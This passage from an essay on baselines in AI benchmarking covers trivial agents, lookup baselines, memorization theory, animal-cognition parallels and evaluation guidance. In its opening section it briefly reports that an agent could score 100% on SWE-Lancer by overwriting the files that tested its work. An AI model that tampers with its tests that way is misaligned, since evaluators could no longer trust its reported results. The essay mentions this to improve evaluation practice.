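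The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful despite this loss. Of every 100 tasks, 62 were possible and 38 were impossible. The agent succeeded on 35, so it solved anywhere from none to 56% of the possible tasks, depending on how many of its successes were on impossible ones. Separate scores for the two groups would settle this.

Other trivial agents expose other faults. One that printed the entire database scored 40% on the airline tasks, because some tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the response. On the retail tasks, it scored 9.6%, compared with 6% for an agent that did nothing. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the files that tested its work, a fault that an agent that does nothing would never reveal.

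A score of zero for a do-nothing agent is therefore limited reassurance, because it shows only that an empty answer fails. In an example report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, Zhu and colleagues write that a do-nothing agent scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". But in the same report they estimate that 11.65% of the benchmark's reference queries are wrong.

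### Wins

Beating a baseline rules out that baseline as an explanation of the score. A model that beats a lookup based on matching words might still lose to a lookup based on meaning. Beating an oracle nearest neighbour rules out more, but a system could still beat it by combining pieces of several stored answers or by using a shortcut that involves no lookup.

Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes a shortcut in the Winograd Schema Challenge, an early test of common sense. In one question, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. People use their knowledge of trees and houses, but a model could choose the roof just because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees.

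In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the test sentences so that they no longer made sense, then gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model. RoBERTa had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases, and it still scored at least 60% on the nonsense versions, where guessing would give 50%. Common sense appeared to add about 30 points when the baseline was guessing, but at most about 20 when it was RoBERTa's own score on nonsense. The nonsense baseline is useful because it keeps the model and its shortcuts but removes the information that the claimed ability needs.

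Beating a baseline also supports claims only about the kind of task tested. Elazar told Ananya that a good score on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. This is too strict if the test items are a fair sample of a larger set, since the score then estimates performance on the whole set. But his point holds for the Winograd test, which samples pronoun questions and provides little evidence about other kinds of common sense.

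In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Anna Rogers argued that researchers had not shown that language models could do anything beyond their training data, and had no method for showing it (abstract in the proceedings of *GenBench*, a workshop on generalization, 2023). Researchers can now test this with mathematics problems that have no published solution, such as those in First Proof.

### Lookups that borrow their learning

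A lookup needs a way to measure similarity, and the best measures often come from trained neural networks. Critics can object that such a lookup already contains much of the learning it is supposed to exclude. Suppose a program decides a legal case by finding the most similar earlier case and copying the verdict. Recognizing which facts make two cases similar may take most of a lawyer's skill, so an AI system that only ties with this program may still have learned a great deal about law.

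The objection applies only to some claims. Tatarchenko and colleagues could fairly use a lookup that used a trained image network, because they were testing whether other networks construct new 3D shapes. The same lookup would have been a poor baseline for a claim that those networks recognize objects.

Running the same lookup with several measures of similarity shows how much learned similarity contributes. On Natural Questions, the lookup by meaning did only slightly better than the lookup by words, so most of its score required no learned similarity. For gene perturbations, the oracle in *The Delta Gap* did far better than the lookup guided by GEARS. Much of the problem there was finding the right stored example, and a model that could do that would have learned something valuable.

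A model can also work partly as a lookup. Feldman notes that deep neural networks behave partly like nearest-neighbour methods in their last hidden layer. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) cites work that deliberately combines the two to "generalize via memorization". For a combined system, measuring how much accuracy drops when the stored examples are removed is more useful than arguing about whether the whole system is a lookup.

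### When memorizing is the best method

A comparison with a lookup can give the impression that memorizing is a defect. Feldman argues that it can be necessary for high accuracy when data contain many rare cases. Take a system that learns to label photographs of animals. A few kinds of picture, such as pigeons seen from the side, are common, but thousands of others are rare. The argument has four steps:

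1. In a training set of n pictures, many rare kinds appear exactly once.
2. If the other pictures give no clue to the right label, the system can get that kind right only by memorizing the label of the single example.
3. Memorizing is worthwhile if the kind makes up about one in n future pictures. It gains almost nothing if the kind is far rarer.
4. One example does not reveal how rare its kind is, so a system that wants the first benefit has to memorize the useless examples too.

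Feldman calculates how much error a system adds by not memorizing, for a case with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples. The most common kind is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the system fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a system that did not fit these examples would have a rate about 7 percentage points higher.

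Feldman also cites experiments with differential privacy, a training method that prevents a model from depending much on any single example. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it. On handwritten digits, which are more uniform, accuracy was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it. The pattern fits the theory, but private training also adds random noise, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

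If Feldman is right, lookup may be close to the best possible method for some rare cases, so a system that ties with it there has not failed. A doctor who recognizes a rare disease because it looks like one earlier patient's is doing the job well. But the tie is not evidence of an ability beyond lookup, so evaluators should judge whether a system is useful separately from whether it generalizes.

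The theory depends on the second step, that nothing else in the data reveals the label. A model that has read a description of a rare bird might recognize the bird without having memorized a labeled photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can generalize by combining rare cases it has memorized. If so, a model could beat a lookup on new combinations and still depend on memorized parts.

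### Could a table explain everything?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme lookup table, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and returns the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, yet Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If so, no score on such a test can prove that a system is intelligent, because the table would have earned the same score.

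Nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge has only ten sensible choices for each word. A ten-word message can then take 10¹⁰ forms, or ten billion. The table needs a reply to every possible sequence of messages, so two such messages require 10²⁰ entries. Eight messages, only 80 words in total, require 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An hour in which the judge typed 1,000 words would require 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

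Storing only part of the table would not help much. A training set of ten trillion words has 10¹³ places where a stored conversation could begin. Even if each gave a different pair of opening messages, they would cover one in ten million of the 10²⁰ possible pairs. Some openings are much more common than others, so a partial table could handle many greetings and stock questions, but in an unusual conversation it would soon have no matching entry. A program that continues to give sensible replies with far less storage must be applying a common rule to many different conversations, which is more than lookup.

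Block anticipated the objection that the machine's table would be too large to fit in the universe. His argument was about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible. But an evaluator has to explain the answers of a system that exists, and such a table cannot be the explanation.

The count applies only to open-ended tests. A table with 1,000 entries, small enough to fit on any phone, can answer every question in a fixed benchmark of 1,000 published questions. An evaluator therefore learns more from a question written after the model was trained than from another thousand that have been online for years.

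### Baselines that keep getting stronger

Critics can respond to any win over a baseline by proposing a better lookup. This is sometimes justified, as when a forecasting contest has used a weak benchmark. But if critics respond to every win by proposing a baseline with more learning built in, no result could count as evidence of an ability.

Animal psychologists have had a similar dispute for more than a century. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, as if he understood how it worked, but Morgan had watched him learn and knew that he had first lifted the latch by accident while pushing his head through the railings. Morgan later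 added that researchers may use the higher explanation when they have independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that scientists can also err in the other direction, and coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see humanlike traits in animals. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick objected that the canon favors the lower explanation even when the evidence supports a higher one equally well. He proposed that researchers prefer neither until the evidence favors one. If a system ties with a baseline, a strict follower of the canon would conclude that the system only copies, while Fitzpatrick's rule would leave the question open. Fitzpatrick's rule gives the better reading because a tie does not identify the mechanism.

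Research on apes shows how such a dispute can progress. In experiments reported in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see. They might have understood what the dominant chimpanzee could see, or they might have followed a simpler rule, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal has faced. Skeptics could devise such a rule to fit each new result.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues first let apes examine a barrier up close. The barrier was opaque for one group and see-through for the other, but the two looked alike from a distance. Both groups then watched the same video, in which someone removed an object while an actor was behind the barrier. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque tended to look where the actor would wrongly expect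 to find the object. A rule based only on what was visible in the video predicts the same response from both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

Critics of AI systems can follow the same practice by naming the baseline before the test and saying where it and the claimed ability would lead to different results. If someone devises a stronger baseline after seeing the results, they should run it on new items, because they may have tuned it to the old ones. The objection that a lookup could match the system is weak if nobody has built that lookup, unless an oracle shows that suitable stored answers exist.

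The right standard also depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. In a test for dangerous abilities, evaluators should not declare a model safe just because it ties with a baseline.

### Rules that require a baseline

Several groups have written rules that bear on baselines. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, and Zhu and colleagues published one for agent benchmarks. ForecastBench, a benchmark introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues in 2024, has built-in baselines. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance for evaluators, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, followed in July with *Best Practice*.

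| Rules | What they ask for | Whom they address | Is a naive baseline compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | A justification that the baselines are appropriate | Scientists who use a model's performance as evidence | No, though journals may require the checklist |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Results for a non-AI baseline and a trivial agent | Developers and users of agent benchmarks | No |
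| ForecastBench | Comparison with simple forecasters run by the organizers | Everyone who enters | In effect, yes |
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Voluntary good practice in benchmark testing | Technical staff who evaluate AI | No |
| International network's guidance | Consideration of human or AI baselines | Outside evaluators | No |

Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the 32 items in REFORMS. One item requires authors to justify their choice of baselines, and another covers duplicates shared by the training and test data. Kapoor and colleagues do not demand strict adherence, and let authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study. An "appropriate" baseline also need not be naive, so authors could satisfy the baseline item by comparing their model only with other complex models.

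The checklist covers research that uses a model's performance to support a scientific claim. It excludes research that aims to improve machine-learning methods, and predictions that companies make for their own use. It would usually exclude a paper that introduces a new forecasting model, or a retailer's sales forecasts, although naive baselines have overturned many claims in these areas.

There is some evidence that checklists change behavior. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. The next year, the organizers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Attitudes to sharing may have been changing anyway, and checking that code exists is easier than checking that a baseline is appropriate. Promises are much less effective when nobody checks them. Kapoor and colleagues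 cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share data on request, but did not do so for 1,669 of the papers.

Two of the 43 items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist concern baselines. One covers non-AI baselines, such as human experts, and the other covers trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, six had reported a non-AI baseline. Only GAIA, a test for general assistants, had reported a trivial agent, which was a search engine. Human results can't replace those of a trivial agent, because they show how hard a task is for someone who attempts it, not whether an agent can pass without attempting it.

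This checklist is voluntary, but running a trivial agent takes little effort and can lead to quick repairs. According to the project's web page, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the team has released a patch for τ-bench that prevents a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%.

ForecastBench's organizers choose the baselines instead of leaving the choice to entrants. They collect probability forecasts for events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. They also run simple forecasters on the same questions, including a naive one and one that copies the crowd's forecast, and rank them alongside the AI systems. Entry is voluntary, but every entrant is compared with these baselines. The Makridakis competitions worked the same way.

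Simple forecasters matter here because a probability forecast can look better than it is. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for every question always scores 0.25. Suppose the events in a set of questions happen only 10% of the time. Answering 10% to every question would score 0.09, and answering 0% would score 0.10. A system that scores 0.12 on these questions does worse than both, even though its score is less than half that of always answering 50%.

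Copying the crowd's forecast is a much harder baseline to beat. It is also a clear example of borrowed learning, because the program is trivial but the number it copies may combine the research of hundreds of people. A system that loses to this baseline could still be a good forecaster, but it would add little for a user who can already see the crowd's forecast. If the system was given that forecast with the question, a tie is no evidence that it can forecast. A further test is to average the system's forecast with the crowd's. An average that beats the crowd would show that the system contributed some information of its own.

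Government guidance is less demanding. NIST published its draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Adoption is voluntary, so the document cannot require a baseline. The international network's guidance builds on the draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It advises them to consider human or AI baselines, "depending on the purpose of the evaluation", and notes that a baseline helps to show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. It also warns about contamination. But an evaluator could follow the advice on baselines and still compare the model only with people. If people scored 60% on a test, the model 80% and a lookup 78%, that evaluator would report a large advantage and miss the more likely explanation, that the model was doing little more than a lookup.

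According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it could use a naive baseline to support a claim of internal validity, since a test that copying can pass does not isolate the ability it is meant to measure.

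Uplift trials are the only kind of evaluation that cannot be run without a baseline. On 24 November 2026, NIST requested comments on its draft guidance for them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The open question for these trials is whether the baseline should be fixed or moving.
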